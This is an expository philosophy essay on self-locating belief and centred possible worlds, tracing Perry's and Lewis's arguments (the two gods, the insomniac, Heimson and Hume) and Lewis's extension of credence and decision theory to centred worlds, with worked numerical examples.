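# Centred and uncentred possible worlds as the objects of credence: Lewis's argument and the problem of defining the probabilities

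## Worlds, centres and degrees of belief

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, such as the belief that it is now Monday. Philosophers distinguish these beliefs from beliefs about what the world is like, because a person can know a great deal about the world and still not know their own place in it. John Perry (1979) gave the standard example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip round the counter, but he could not catch up. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

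Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was right. He then came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess", and it is hard to say which belief that is without using the word "I". The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the shop" fails in the same way. It also doesn't help to say that the belief is about a certain man, however the believer thinks of him. Perry imagines that there are mirrors at either end of the counter and that he sees himself in them without knowing it. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess". That is a belief about John Perry, but it would make him push the cart faster instead of stopping.

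Times and places raise the same difficulty. A professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he stays seated in his office until noon, when he gets up because he has come to believe that it starts now. Two lost campers could both believe everything in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

Beliefs also come in degrees. One of the campers might think it 70% likely that this is Gilmore Lake. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To give a theory of credences, we have to specify whether these probabilities attach to ways the world might be or to ways one's own situation in the world might be.

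### Worlds, propositions and credences

A possible world is a complete way everything might be, through all time, with no marked person or moment. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) uses "proposition" to mean a set of possible worlds. For example, the proposition that it rains in Oslo on 7 March 2030 is the set of all worlds in which it does. Such a set is called an uncentred proposition, and it has the same truth value for everyone in a given world. This is a coarse way to sort beliefs. Both 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 hold at every world, so on this definition they are the same proposition, although someone may believe the first and not have worked out the second. Lewis knew this but set it aside, on the hunch that the problem is independent of the question of self-location.

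Credences over worlds obey the ordinary rules of probability. Say that a commuter cares about two things on a certain date, whether it rains and whether her train is late. If nothing else matters, the worlds fall into four groups:

| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in a proposition is the sum over the worlds in it, so her credence in rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and her credence in a late train is also 0.4. The conditional probability of A given E is the share of E's probability that lies inside A:

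P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above 0.

For rain given a late train, that is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Conditionalization is the rule that, when one learns E and nothing more, one's new credence in A should equal one's old credence in A given E. When the commuter learns that the train is late, she sets the two "on time" groups to 0 and divides the rest by 0.4, which gives 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for dry weather. Because the rule only eliminates worlds and rescales the credences in the rest, a proposition that reaches credence 1 stays there. This suits a hypothesis such as that the atomic number of lead is 82, whose truth-value does not change while the evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that the rule was meant for this sort of inquiry.

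This leaves open what the points of the space are. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Austin and Chalmers on two tubes cases*, says that if degrees of belief are to be probabilities, their objects must combine in the way that "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences. Each object can then be represented as a set of points. Whole worlds are the familiar choice of point, but Schwarz thinks they will not do for many purposes, since possibilities for the universe as a whole leave no room for beliefs about oneself.

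The shopper shows the limits of uncentred worlds, but the case has to be set up carefully. In Perry's own telling, he may well have also learned something about the world: that the man with the torn sack was John Perry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes a version in which he already believed that John Perry was making the mess, but did not realise that he was John Perry. In that version, his discovery rules out no world he had left open, yet his behaviour changes completely.

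### Marking a centre

One remedy is to use possibilities smaller than worlds, which W. V. Quine described a decade before Perry's shopper example. In Quine's case, as Lewis retells it, a cat chased by a dog wants to get on to a roof. If the objects of the cat's desires and fears are sets of worlds, it wants the worlds in which it is on the roof and fears those in which the dog has it. But some worlds contain many similar cats, dogs and roofs, and in one of these a cat just like this one is safe on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws. That world seems to belong in both sets. Quine therefore paired each world with a designated point of space and time inside a cat, which he specified as the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. The cat then wants the pairs whose point is in a cat on a roof and fears the pairs whose point is in a cat in a dog's jaws. The troublesome world appears in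 both sets, but with different points, so no pair is in both.

A centred world is a possible world together with a centre, which is an individual and a time marked within that world. It can be written as a triple (w, t, i), for world, time and individual. Shen-yi Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, compares a possible world to a map and a centred world to the same map with an arrow reading "you are here". Quine's centre was only a place and time, but Lewis noticed that two cats might conceivably occupy the same spot, and suggested marking an inhabitant of the world instead. A centred proposition is a set of centred worlds. For example, if the meeting starts at noon in a given world, "The meeting starts now" includes that world centred on the professor at noon, but not the same world centred on the professor at half past eleven.

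Every uncentred proposition has a centred counterpart. If the proposition is a set of worlds P, its counterpart is the set of all centred worlds (w, t, i) whose world w is in P. The proposition that it rains in Oslo on 7 March 2030 becomes the set of all positions, anyone's and at any time, in worlds where it rains there on that date. Believing the centred version means believing that one lives in such a world, which is equivalent to believing the original proposition. The translation loses nothing, since different sets of worlds yield different sets of centred worlds, provided that every world contains at least one centre. Otherwise, two propositions that differed only over a world without a centre would have the same counterpart. Lewis avoids this problem by counting each world as an inhabitant of itself.

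Not every centred proposition corresponds to a set of worlds. Let w be the world of the supermarket, let t be the moment of Perry's discovery, and suppose there is one other shopper, whose sack is intact. "I am making a mess" contains (w, t, Perry) but not (w, t, the other shopper). A centred proposition that corresponds to a set of worlds must contain both or neither, because membership depends only on the world. So "I am making a mess" does not correspond to any set of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls centred propositions "boring" when they have an uncentred equivalent and "interesting" when they do not. Someone who moves from worlds to centred worlds can therefore still say everything they could before, but whether anyone needs the interesting propositions is open to argument. Lewis argued that we do, using cases in which a subject knows exactly which world is actual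 but is still ignorant of something.

### Before Lewis

Philosophers had noticed that beliefs about oneself resist translation before the apparatus of centres existed. Peter Geach published a two-page note on such beliefs in 1957, and Arthur Prior argued along similar lines in 1967. Hector-Neri Castañeda did the most sustained work, beginning in 1966. He held that in a sentence like "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire" no name or description can replace the word "he", since the editor might know that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire without knowing that he himself is. Quine had been giving his lecture on the cat at American universities since the spring of 1965, according to Juan Roig Gironella (1976). It appeared in print as Quine (1968), in *Propositional Objects*, and again in a book of essays in 1969, which is the date usually given. Quine gave up the theory in favour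 of patterns of sensory stimulation as the objects of the most primitive attitudes and linguistic objects for the rest. Lewis complained that this lost the advantage of having one sort of object for all attitudes. Perry, who acknowledged a large debt to Castañeda, took up the matter in a 1977 paper on Frege and published the shopper example two years later.

Perry did not conclude that credences or beliefs should attach to centred propositions. He considered something very close to them, propositions true or false only at a person and a time, and found that they did not solve his problem. The other shopper, like anybody else, could believe that "I am making a mess" was true for Perry at that moment, and he would feel no need to look in his own cart. Perry therefore left the things believed as they were and located the difference in the state by which a person believes them. His objection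 has force against a view on which one can believe a centred proposition on another person's behalf. On Lewis's view one cannot, because to believe a centred proposition just is to place oneself among the centres it contains. Perry has not given up his basic claim, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) he still answers the title's question with a yes.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the version that matters, the shopper is uncertain only about his place in the world. Someone can also be uncertain about both the world and their place in it, and Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) introduced philosophers to a puzzle about how the two uncertainties interact. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday however it lands. If it lands heads, they then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands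 tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this beforehand, but when she wakes she cannot tell from her experience which day it is or how the coin landed.

| World | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | awake (H1) | asleep |
| Tails | awake (T1) | awake (T2) |

If we ignore everything else that might vary, there are two worlds, heads and tails, and three waking centres, H1, T1 and T2. When Beauty wakes, her credence that the coin landed heads should be 1/2 on one view and 1/3 on the rival view.

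The two worlds in the example yield four propositions, understood as sets of worlds: the empty set, heads, tails, and the set of both worlds. The three centres yield eight sets of centres. Four of these correspond to the sets of worlds, with heads containing only H1 and tails containing T1 and T2. The other four, which include "it is Monday" (H1 and T1) and "it is Tuesday" (T2 alone), correspond to no set of worlds.

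The count also assumes that "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed heads and it is Monday" must have the same credence, since Beauty is awake on heads only on Monday and both therefore pick out the same centre, H1. Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, denies this. He gives the uncentred proposition that the coin landed heads a credence of 1/2 and the centred proposition that it landed heads and today is Monday a credence of 1/3, which no single distribution over the three centres can do. To allow this, he denies that an uncentred proposition is a special kind of centred proposition. As a result, Beauty's credences about the coin and her credences about the coin and the day are no longer defined on a single space.

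To assign a probability, Beauty must first choose a space of possibilities. The two worlds are enough for a question about the coin, but they cannot represent "it is Monday". If she chooses the centres, the fairness of the coin settles only the probabilities of the worlds, at 1/2 each. She must still decide how to divide the probability of the tails world between its Monday and its Tuesday, and whether a world with two wakings should get more weight than a world with one.

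If a researcher tells Sleeping Beauty that it is Monday, she can rule out T2 and rescale her other credences, just as the commuter ruled out the punctual trains. But when she fell asleep she was certain that it was Sunday, and when she wakes she is certain that it is not. Conditionalization cannot lower a credence from 1, so she needs a further rule for the passing of time. She can try to check the credences she settles on against how the coin falls over many repetitions of the experiment, or against the bets they would lead her to accept.

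## Lewis's argument that some belief is not about which world is actual

Until shortly before 1979, Lewis thought that the objects of belief were propositions, understood as sets of worlds. His 1979 paper replaces propositions with properties, on the grounds that a property can serve as the object of a belief whenever a proposition can, and also in some cases where no proposition can.

Lewis needed the first thesis because he wanted every belief to have the same kind of object. Beliefs and desires work together to produce behaviour, and we describe how they do so using logical relations between their objects. Someone who believes that the meeting is either here or upstairs, and then learns that it is not here, goes upstairs. Such relations are hard to state if beliefs have different kinds of object. Brian Loar had already suggested in 1976 that certain exceptional beliefs consist in ascribing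 a property to oneself, and Lewis proposed to treat all beliefs that way.

### Exchanging propositions for properties

Lewis takes a property to be the set of all possible beings, actual or not, that have it. Being left-handed is the set of left-handers from every world. He also counts as properties those that people have only because of what their world is like, such as living in a world where people will one day inhabit five planets. Properties match the centred propositions of the previous section, so being left-handed corresponds to the set of worlds centred on someone left-handed.

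For any proposition P, let P* be its centred counterpart, the property of living in a world where P holds. On Lewis's account, to believe P is to self-ascribe P*, that is, to take oneself to have it. He then proves that the correspondence is one-to-one, so different propositions have different counterparts. Suppose that X and Y are different propositions but X* and Y* are the same property. Since X and Y are different sets of worlds, some world w belongs to one and not the other. Say that X holds at w and Y does not. Then any inhabitant of w has X* but lacks Y*, which is impossible if they are the same property.

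The proof is sound, given that every world has an inhabitant, but a few philosophers doubt that the exchange is harmless. Turner, in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes one difficulty. My belief that there is no world peace ought to count as true at some worlds where I was never born. But if a belief is true at a world only when the believer has the believed property there, mine cannot be true at those worlds, because I have no properties there. Peter Markie raised a related problem about thoughts of one's own non-existence. Descartes can consider the possibility that he never existed, yet nobody could have the property of not existing.

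Feit (1996), in *Subjectivity and the Objects of Belief*, answers Markie with a different property, that of being such that everything is distinct from Descartes. Every inhabitant of a world without Descartes has it. A similar reply handles the world peace example. A property that corresponds to a proposition belongs to all of a world's inhabitants or to none, so we can ask whether its inhabitants have the property even though I am not one of them. This preserves the first thesis, although its defender can no longer say that a belief is true at a world just when the believer has the property there.

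### Lingens in the library

Lewis's argument for the second thesis begins with a character of Perry's, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac who is lost in the library at Stanford. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building, and the more he reads, the more possible worlds he can rule out. He may learn that Rudolf Lingens is in aisle five on the sixth floor of the Main Library and still not know that he is Lingens or that this is aisle five.

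Reading alone will not help him, because whatever a book tells him about the world rules out either all the positions in a possible world or none of them. However many books he reads, he might still be any inhabitant of any world that remains.

Lingens can nevertheless work out who he is, because he can also look around. Suppose that he sees a green lamp beside a broken chair, and let S be the situation of someone who has exactly his present view. He can then reason as follows:

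- I am in situation S.
- Only one person is ever in situation S, and that is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five.
- So I am Rudolf Lingens, and I am in aisle five.

Lingens could get the second line, which is uncentred, from his books. The first is already centred, since in a world with several people some are in S and others are not. Lewis's point is that Lingens combined a centred belief from perception with what he read, and did not derive a centred belief from uncentred ones alone.

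This also shows a weakness in the example. Before Lingens finishes his reading, he does not know that the man beside the green lamp is Rudolf Lingens. Someone who thinks that all ignorance is uncentred can say that he simply lacks this ordinary fact about the world. Many everyday examples have the same problem. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, imagines a sailor called Tom who has a detailed map but whose satellite positioning has failed. Tom does not know where he is, but he also does not know where Tom's ship is on that date, which he could learn from a complete description of the world. To isolate self-locating ignorance, we need someone who has no relevant uncentred fact left to learn.

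### The two gods

Lewis therefore imagined two gods who live in the same world. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows exactly which world is actual, so he knows every uncentred proposition that is true there, including how many gods there are and what each one throws. But neither knows which of the two he is. The argument can be set out in four steps:

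1. The gods' situation is possible.
2. If the god on the tallest mountain learned that he lived there, he would know something that he does not know now.
3. He already knows every uncentred proposition that is true at his world.
4. So what he would come to know is not an uncentred proposition.

Lewis adds that the god would come to self-ascribe the property of living on the tallest mountain. He has that property and the other god lacks it, so the property does not correspond to any set of worlds.

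We can make the same point with credences. The god gives credence 1 to a single world, so any set of worlds gets credence 1 if it contains that world and 0 otherwise. If he is 50% confident that he is on the tallest mountain, the object of that credence cannot be a set of worlds.

Lewis says that the gods' situation is surely possible, and suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well and so be unable to tell where they are looking from. Some such explanation is needed, because otherwise a god could reason as Lingens did. For example, if he felt cold and knew that only one of the gods ever did, he could work out which one he was. So the gods must have matching experiences, or at least none that would reveal their position, and it is hard to imagine throwing a thunderbolt without noticing any sign of it. I do not think this difficulty matters much, since the argument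 does not need the thunderbolts. Any two people with matching experiences in one fully known world would do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions variants with pairs of amnesiacs and with universes whose two halves mirror each other.

Robert Stalnaker's more serious objection is that a god who does not know which god he is cannot really know which world is actual, since he has not ruled out a world just like it in which the two gods have changed places. Feit develops a second argument, from a footnote in a later paper of Lewis's, that does not rely on omniscience. Suppose we have a complete list of the uncentred propositions that somebody believes, and in every world that fits the list, a certain woman, Ida, is the only left-handed person. We cannot tell from the list whether the believer thinks "I am left-handed", because we cannot tell whether the believer is Ida. But if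 beliefs had only uncentred propositions as their objects, the list should settle everything the person believes. Stalnaker could answer that we also need to know who the believer is. Feit thinks the believer's identity should be irrelevant to how the world is according to the believer. He finds the argument compelling but accepts that others may not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis's argument has the same form as Frank Jackson's argument against materialism, in which someone who knows all the physical facts about colour vision seems to learn something on first seeing red. Some of Jackson's critics reply that she gains an ability but no new knowledge. One could likewise say that a god who learned which god he was would gain only the ability to find his way about, and no new knowledge.

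That reply is less convincing for the gods. An ability is neither true nor false, but a god who guesses that he is on the coldest mountain may be mistaken. He can also draw conclusions from the guess, for example that he throws thunderbolts. And learning which mountain he is on could change what he does. Torre (2006), in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, describes a party beside a swimming pool. He smells burning hair, so he knows that someone's hair is on fire. He then sees a man's reflection in the water and knows that this man's hair is on fire. He jumps into the pool only when he realises that the hair is his own. The natural explanation for the jump is that he has learned something.

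This does not yet establish Lewis's second thesis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, the premise is only that each god fails to be in some state of belief, and that this failure is a kind of ignorance. Perry could accept that, because he distinguishes the state a believer is in from the thing believed. It follows that a list of the uncentred propositions a person believes leaves something out, but not that the missing item is another object of belief. Lewis grants that Perry's more complicated scheme works as well as his own, and doubts only that the added complication has any benefit.

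If propositions are sets of worlds, Lewis's two gods know every proposition, because only one world is compatible with what they know. Ninan observes in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* that someone with a finer-grained notion of a proposition need not agree. Such a person can say that "I am on the tallest mountain" expresses a further proposition, which no sentence without a word like "I" expresses and which the god does not yet know. The argument would then show that propositions are not sets of worlds, but leave open whether they have the same truth value for everyone. This limits Lewis's conclusion without refuting it, since he was explicitly attacking the view that the objects of belief are sets of worlds.

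Ninan also reports a suspicion that there is nothing special about the first person in these cases. In Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's version of the supermarket story, a shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, and she keeps walking past Superman. When she realises that they are the same man, her beliefs and behaviour change much as Perry's did. This is an instance of Frege's puzzle, which is that a rational person can believe something of a thing under one name but not under another. For example, someone can know that Hesperus is a planet without knowing that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to Venus. The god likewise knows that the god on the tallest mountain lives there, but does not know that he himself does.

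For a theory that uses sets of worlds, however, the two kinds of case differ. A person who has not realised that Hesperus is Phosphorus leaves open worlds in which one bright body appears in the evening and another in the morning. We can represent her ignorance by including those worlds among her possibilities. We cannot represent the god's ignorance this way, because only one world is possible for him. Ninan concedes that it is harder to build a case that has the gods' structure but does not involve the first person.

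### A sleepless night

Lewis's insomniac is a human counterpart of the gods. He lies awake all night on 13–14 February 1978 without keeping track of the time, and his state of mind changes little from one hour to the next. He knows well enough what sort of world he lives in, and he knows that he spends this night lying awake and wondering what time it is, but at 3:49 a.m. he is still wondering.

It matters that the night is monotonous, because if he had heard a single dog bark, he would have an uncentred fact to learn, namely when the dog barked. As it is, he already knows that he is awake and wondering at 3:49, but he knows the same about 2:15 and 4:30. He need not be omniscient, as long as none of the facts about the world that he is missing would tell him the time.

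The insomniac's case raises the question of who has the belief. The insomniac is spread out over many years, and he knows where his whole life is located in space and time. Lewis concludes that a time-slice of him, a more or less momentary stage, wonders what time it is. The slice at 3:49 has the property of being at 3:49 but does not self-ascribe it. Lewis needs slices because, in his theory, a thing either has a property or lacks it, and cannot have it at some times and lack it at others.

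Someone who would rather avoid time-slices can put the time into the centre instead. The insomniac then leaves open triples (w, t, i) with the same world and individual but different times, and each god leaves open triples with the same world but different individuals. Both ways of describing the insomniac give the same set of possibilities, so the argument does not depend on a view about how people persist through time.

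### The hikers and the bear

A separate argument starts from differences in what people do, and it doesn't require anyone to be omniscient or ignorant. Perry's 1977 paper on Frege describes two hikers, one of whom is being attacked by a bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them John and David. Both believe that a bear is attacking John and that David is looking on, but John curls up into a ball while David runs for help.

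John and David plausibly act differently because they believe different things. John thinks "a bear is attacking me", and David does not. But they agree about every relevant fact about the world, so they do not differ in which relevant uncentred propositions they believe. If the objects of belief are properties, the difference is easy to describe. John self-ascribes being attacked by a bear, and David self-ascribes watching someone else being attacked.

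Neither man is in doubt about who he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that arguments from ignorance have to use strange cases, because most people can pick themselves out by some description, and information about whoever fits that description would remove their ignorance. An argument from difference can use common cases, because the two people only have to share the beliefs that bear on what they do. The argument also extends to desire. If one dancer wants to lead and her partner wants to follow, they prefer the same worlds but want different things.

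A sceptic could say that the hikers differ in their circumstances, not their beliefs, since David is in a position to run and John is not. Torre's party example is less open to this objection because it compares one man, beside a pool with his hair on fire, just before and just after he realises that the hair is his. His situation and his wish to avoid being burned stay the same, so a change of belief is the obvious explanation for his jump.

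### Heimson and Hume

The hikers have the same uncentred beliefs but behave differently. Lewis also took up a case of Perry's in which two people seem to believe the same thing but only one is right. Heimson, a madman, believes that he is the philosopher David Hume, and Hume also believed that he was Hume.

This causes two problems for the view that the objects of belief are sets of worlds. One is that Heimson could not have been Hume. No world contains a person who is both of them, so the set of worlds in which Heimson is Hume is empty. The set of worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5 is the same empty set, but Heimson does not seem to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The property of being Hume is not empty, since Hume had it, and Heimson can self-ascribe it even though he could never have it. Ninan objects that the problem is not about the first person. Heimson's loyal wife may believe that Heimson is Hume,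 and her belief has the same empty set as its object. I think he is right, and that this part of the case adds nothing to the argument for centred propositions.

In the other problem, Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. Lewis holds that the two men then believe the same thing, because we assign objects to beliefs to describe states of the head and the behaviour they lead to. If the shared object were a proposition, it would have a single truth value at their world, so both men would be right or both would be wrong. But only Hume is right. The object is therefore something that can be true of one man and false of the other, such as the property of being Hume.

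The argument assumes that people in the same internal mental state have beliefs with the same objects. Many philosophers reject this assumption because they think that what a person believes also depends on their surroundings. They can say that Hume believed a truth about Hume, while Heimson believes a falsehood about Heimson. Ninan points out that it would be strange if the case for self-locating belief depended on this assumption, since the assumption is unpopular and the conclusion is widely accepted.

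Ninan thinks that there is a distinctive problem about the first person, and that it arises because philosophers use the objects of belief both to explain what people do and to say when they agree. Torre uses an example to illustrate why one object cannot do both. He imagines being at a party where his hair is on fire. Sam sees it and runs over to help, while Torre jumps into the pool. They agree about whose hair is burning but act differently, so an object of belief that they share will account for their agreement but not for the difference in their behaviour. Susan, who is out of sight and has no idea that Torre's hair is burning, finds that her own hair is on fire, and she and Torre each try to put out their own. An object that they share will explain why they act alike, but sharing it does not make them agree about anything.

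Lewis's properties are suited to explaining action, but he has to account for agreement separately. On his view, Sam self-ascribes a more complicated property, such as seeing a man whose hair is on fire, and he counts as having a belief about Torre because Torre is the man he sees. Giving priority to explaining action seems right for someone who wants to assign credences and act on them, since the hikers have to use their credences to decide whether to curl up or run.

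### Belief as finding one's place

Lewis says that all belief is self-locating, though someone persuaded by these cases could use properties only for beliefs like those in the cases above and keep uncentred propositions for the rest. He asks us to think of everyone who has beliefs as one population spread across space, time and the possible worlds. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone places himself among the members who live in worlds where it does, and someone who believes that it is now noon places himself among those who live at noon. Lewis sees no good reason to allow beliefs that divide the population along the borders between worlds but forbid beliefs that divide it within a world.

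This way of thinking comes naturally to Lewis because he is a realist about possible worlds. He holds that other worlds are concrete things like ours, with their own inhabitants, so finding out which world is actual is like finding out which country one is in. Most philosophers think that there is only one concrete world and that the others are abstract representations of how it might have been. On their view, there is no population spread across worlds to divide. When they learn that the glue dissolves in acetone, they learn which representation is correct, and it is at best a metaphor to say that they have found their place among the worlds. The charge that uncentred propositions impose an arbitrary restriction is therefore much less persuasive for them.

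Most of the rest of Lewis's argument, including the examples of the gods, the insomniac and the hikers, does not require other worlds to be concrete. Replacing propositions with properties requires only worlds that represent at least one individual, and Lewis himself says that most uses of possible worlds work equally well on either view of what worlds are. Milano uses centred worlds throughout her thesis without taking a position on what possible worlds are. One detail has to change. On Lewis's view each individual lives in only one world, so specifying the individual also specifies the world. If the same person can exist in several worlds, we have to specify both, as the triple (w, t, i) does.

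Markie objects that if all belief is self-locating, we lose the distinction between thinking about oneself and thinking about other things. In his example, Hume spends Monday absorbed in chemistry, concludes that the glue dissolves in acetone, and is not aware of himself at all. On Tuesday he broods about himself and decides that he needs a new career. On Lewis's theory, he self-ascribes a property on both days. Feit replies that the properties are of different kinds, because Monday's belongs to everyone in Hume's world or to nobody, while Tuesday's belongs to some people there and not others. A person can self-ascribe the first kind without thinking about himself in any ordinary sense. I think this answers Markie, but it also shows that when Lewis calls a belief about glue "self-locating", he does not imply that the believer is thinking about himself in the ordinary sense.

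### What self-ascription is

Lewis argues for this quickly and introduces the term "self-ascribe" without explaining it. Cappelen and Dever, and later Richard Holton, objected that his solution depends on this unexplained relation. A god can think about the property of living on the tallest mountain, or attribute it to whichever god throws manna, without learning anything about himself. He learns who he is only if he self-ascribes the property. They argue that a new kind of object of belief therefore solves nothing without a new and mysterious relation to it.

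A defender of Lewis can reply by spelling the theory out in terms of centred worlds. Leaving times aside, the theory has two rules:

- A person believes herself to be F if and only if, in every centred world (w, i) compatible with what she believes, the individual i is F in w.
- A belief whose object is a set C of centred worlds is true if and only if the pair of the believer's own world and the believer herself is in C.

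Each god's beliefs are compatible with two centred worlds, one centred on the god on the tallest mountain and the other on the god on the coldest mountain. "I live on the tallest mountain" is true at only one of them, so by the first rule each god believes neither that he lives there nor that he does not. Heimson's beliefs are compatible only with worlds centred on Hume. The actual world centred on Heimson is not among them, so by the second rule his belief is false, though the same belief is true when Hume holds it.

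On this reading, to say that someone self-ascribes a property is to say that she has a belief with that property as its object, and that we judge the belief's truth by whether she has the property. Self-ascription is therefore not an extra mental act. Lewis's theory does not explain what it takes for a centred world to be compatible with someone's beliefs. But the theory that uses whole worlds also describes a person's beliefs by the worlds compatible with them, and it takes that notion of compatibility for granted too. A critic who objects to the unexplained notion in Lewis's theory should also object to it in the other theory.

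The reply does not reduce self-locating belief to anything simpler. Suppose a man sees his own burning trousers reflected and thinks they are someone else's. He does not yet believe that his own trousers are on fire. The rules give this result only if the centred worlds compatible with his beliefs include some in which the individual at the centre sees another man's trousers on fire. To know that those worlds should be included, we must already know what he believes about himself.

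## Lewis's step from belief to credence and choice

The cases so far mostly concern what a person believes outright. Someone who has to act usually has only degrees of belief, along with preferences among possible outcomes. On page 534 of his 1979 paper, Lewis asks what happens to decision theory if all attitudes are self-locating, and answers "very little". He replaces the space of worlds with a space of centred worlds and leaves everything else as it was.

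Lewis turned to decision theory because of his view of common-sense psychology, which he thought implicitly defines beliefs and desires as whatever states play certain causal roles. If we made that psychology systematic, he thought, it would look a lot like Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent's probabilities and utilities jointly determine what it is rational to do. Schwarz, in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, contrasts this approach with starting from the meaning of ordinary belief reports. Lewis regretted that the two subjects had become entangled. For him, the objects of belief have to work in a theory of choice, whether or not they match the grammar of "Lingens believes that ...".

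### The same sums over smaller points

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants a possibility to be actual. Suppose the commuter from the first section, whose credence in rain is 0.4, is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She gives a day with the umbrella a utility of 8 whatever the weather, a dry day without it 10, and a wet day without it 0. The expected value of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 8, and leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. According to what Armendt (1986) calls an old and familiar idea, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. By this rule, the commuter should take the umbrella.

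If the points are worlds, we can write the theory as two formulas, in the form that Richard Jeffrey gave it:

P(A) = the sum of P(w), over every world w in A

V(A) = the sum of P(w | A) × u(w), over every world w in A

Here u(w) is the utility of the world w, and V(A) is the value of A being true. If A says that the agent takes a certain option, V(A) is the expected value of that option. With infinitely many worlds the sums become integrals. Lewis's proposal is to put a centred world (w, t, i) wherever the formulas have w:

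P(A) = the sum of P(w, t, i), over every centred world (w, t, i) in A

V(A) = the sum of P(w, t, i | A) × u(w, t, i), over every centred world (w, t, i) in A

A is now a set of centred worlds.

The two pairs of formulas agree if, within each world, all centres have the same utility and A contains either all or none of them. The probability of a world is the total probability of its centres, so under these conditions summing over centres gives the same result as summing over worlds.

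Lewis argues that utilities vary within a world. He is looking forward to next Wednesday evening, when he will have finished with graduate admissions and can think "Thank goodness that's over". He already knows that he lives in a world where admissions work takes place at certain times and not at others, and he is not content. He wants to be located after the work ends, so (w, Wednesday evening, Lewis) has a higher utility than (w, now, Lewis).

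Lewis also adds desires to the story of the two gods. Suppose that they survey their whole world, find it very good, and want to live in exactly that world, but that neither cares much which god he is. If one of them then came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he does now. But he would not want any further uncentred proposition to be true, since he already wanted every truth about that world to hold.

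### The amnesiacs at Stanford and Widener

Lewis's example brings back Lingens, who now knows almost enough to get out of the library. He may be in aisle five on the sixth floor at Stanford, in which case he should go down, or on a lower floor of the stacks at Widener, Harvard's main library, in which case he should go up. He has read that an amnesiac is lost in each library, and he has worked out that he is one of the two. The example works only if he knows nothing about himself that he also knows to be true of only one of them.

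Each amnesiac will go either up or down, so there are four kinds of world, and Lingens could be either man in any of them. Each row of the table below is a kind of world. The case numbers are Lewis's, and a case is good if Lingens gets out.

| Stanford amnesiac goes | Widener amnesiac goes | Lingens is at Stanford | Lingens is at Widener |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | Case 1: good | Case 3: bad |
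| up | down | Case 2: bad | Case 4: bad |
| down | up | Case 5: good | Case 7: good |
| up | up | Case 6: bad | Case 8: good |

If Lingens goes down, he brings about case 1, 3, 4 or 5, and if he goes up, he brings about case 2, 6, 7 or 8. Cases 1 and 3 can belong to the same world, in which both men go down and the man at Stanford gets out but the man at Widener does not. The cases differ only in which man Lingens is. Lewis describes them as about 3000 miles apart within a single world.

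Lewis gives no numbers, but it is easy to add some. Let Lingens have credence 0.7 that he is the Stanford amnesiac, and let getting out have utility 1 and staying lost utility 0. Suppose he also thinks that each man is as likely to go up as down, independently of the other man and of which one he himself is. Each of the four Stanford cases then has probability 0.7 / 4 = 0.175, and each of the four Widener cases has probability 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. Going down succeeds in cases 1 and 5, and going up succeeds in cases 7 and 8, so:

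V(I go down) = (0.175 + 0.175) / (0.175 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.175) = 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7

V(I go up) = (0.075 + 0.075) / (0.175 + 0.175 + 0.075 + 0.075) = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3

He should go down. These figures do not depend on what he thinks the other man will do, provided his own choice gives him no evidence about which man he is.

He could not have got this answer from the probabilities of the worlds. Each row of the table totals 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.25. Someone else in the same predicament might have a credence of only 0.2 in being at Stanford. His Stanford cases would have probability 0.05 each and his Widener cases 0.2 each, so every row would again total 0.25. But for him, going down would succeed with probability 0.2 and going up with probability 0.8. The first man should therefore go down and the second should go up, although they give the same credence to every kind of world.

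Lingens's options are not sets of worlds either. "I go down" contains case 4 but not case 2, and those cases can also share a world. If he could evaluate only sets of worlds, he could ask how good it would be if the Stanford amnesiac went down, but not how good it would be if he himself did.

Lingens needs centred probabilities even if he wants nothing for himself. Suppose he cares only about how many of the two amnesiacs get out. The utility of a case then depends on the world alone, and is 1 in the first row, 0 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. With the same probabilities as before, going down has an expected value of 1.2 and going up 0.8. The difference comes from his credence about which man he is.

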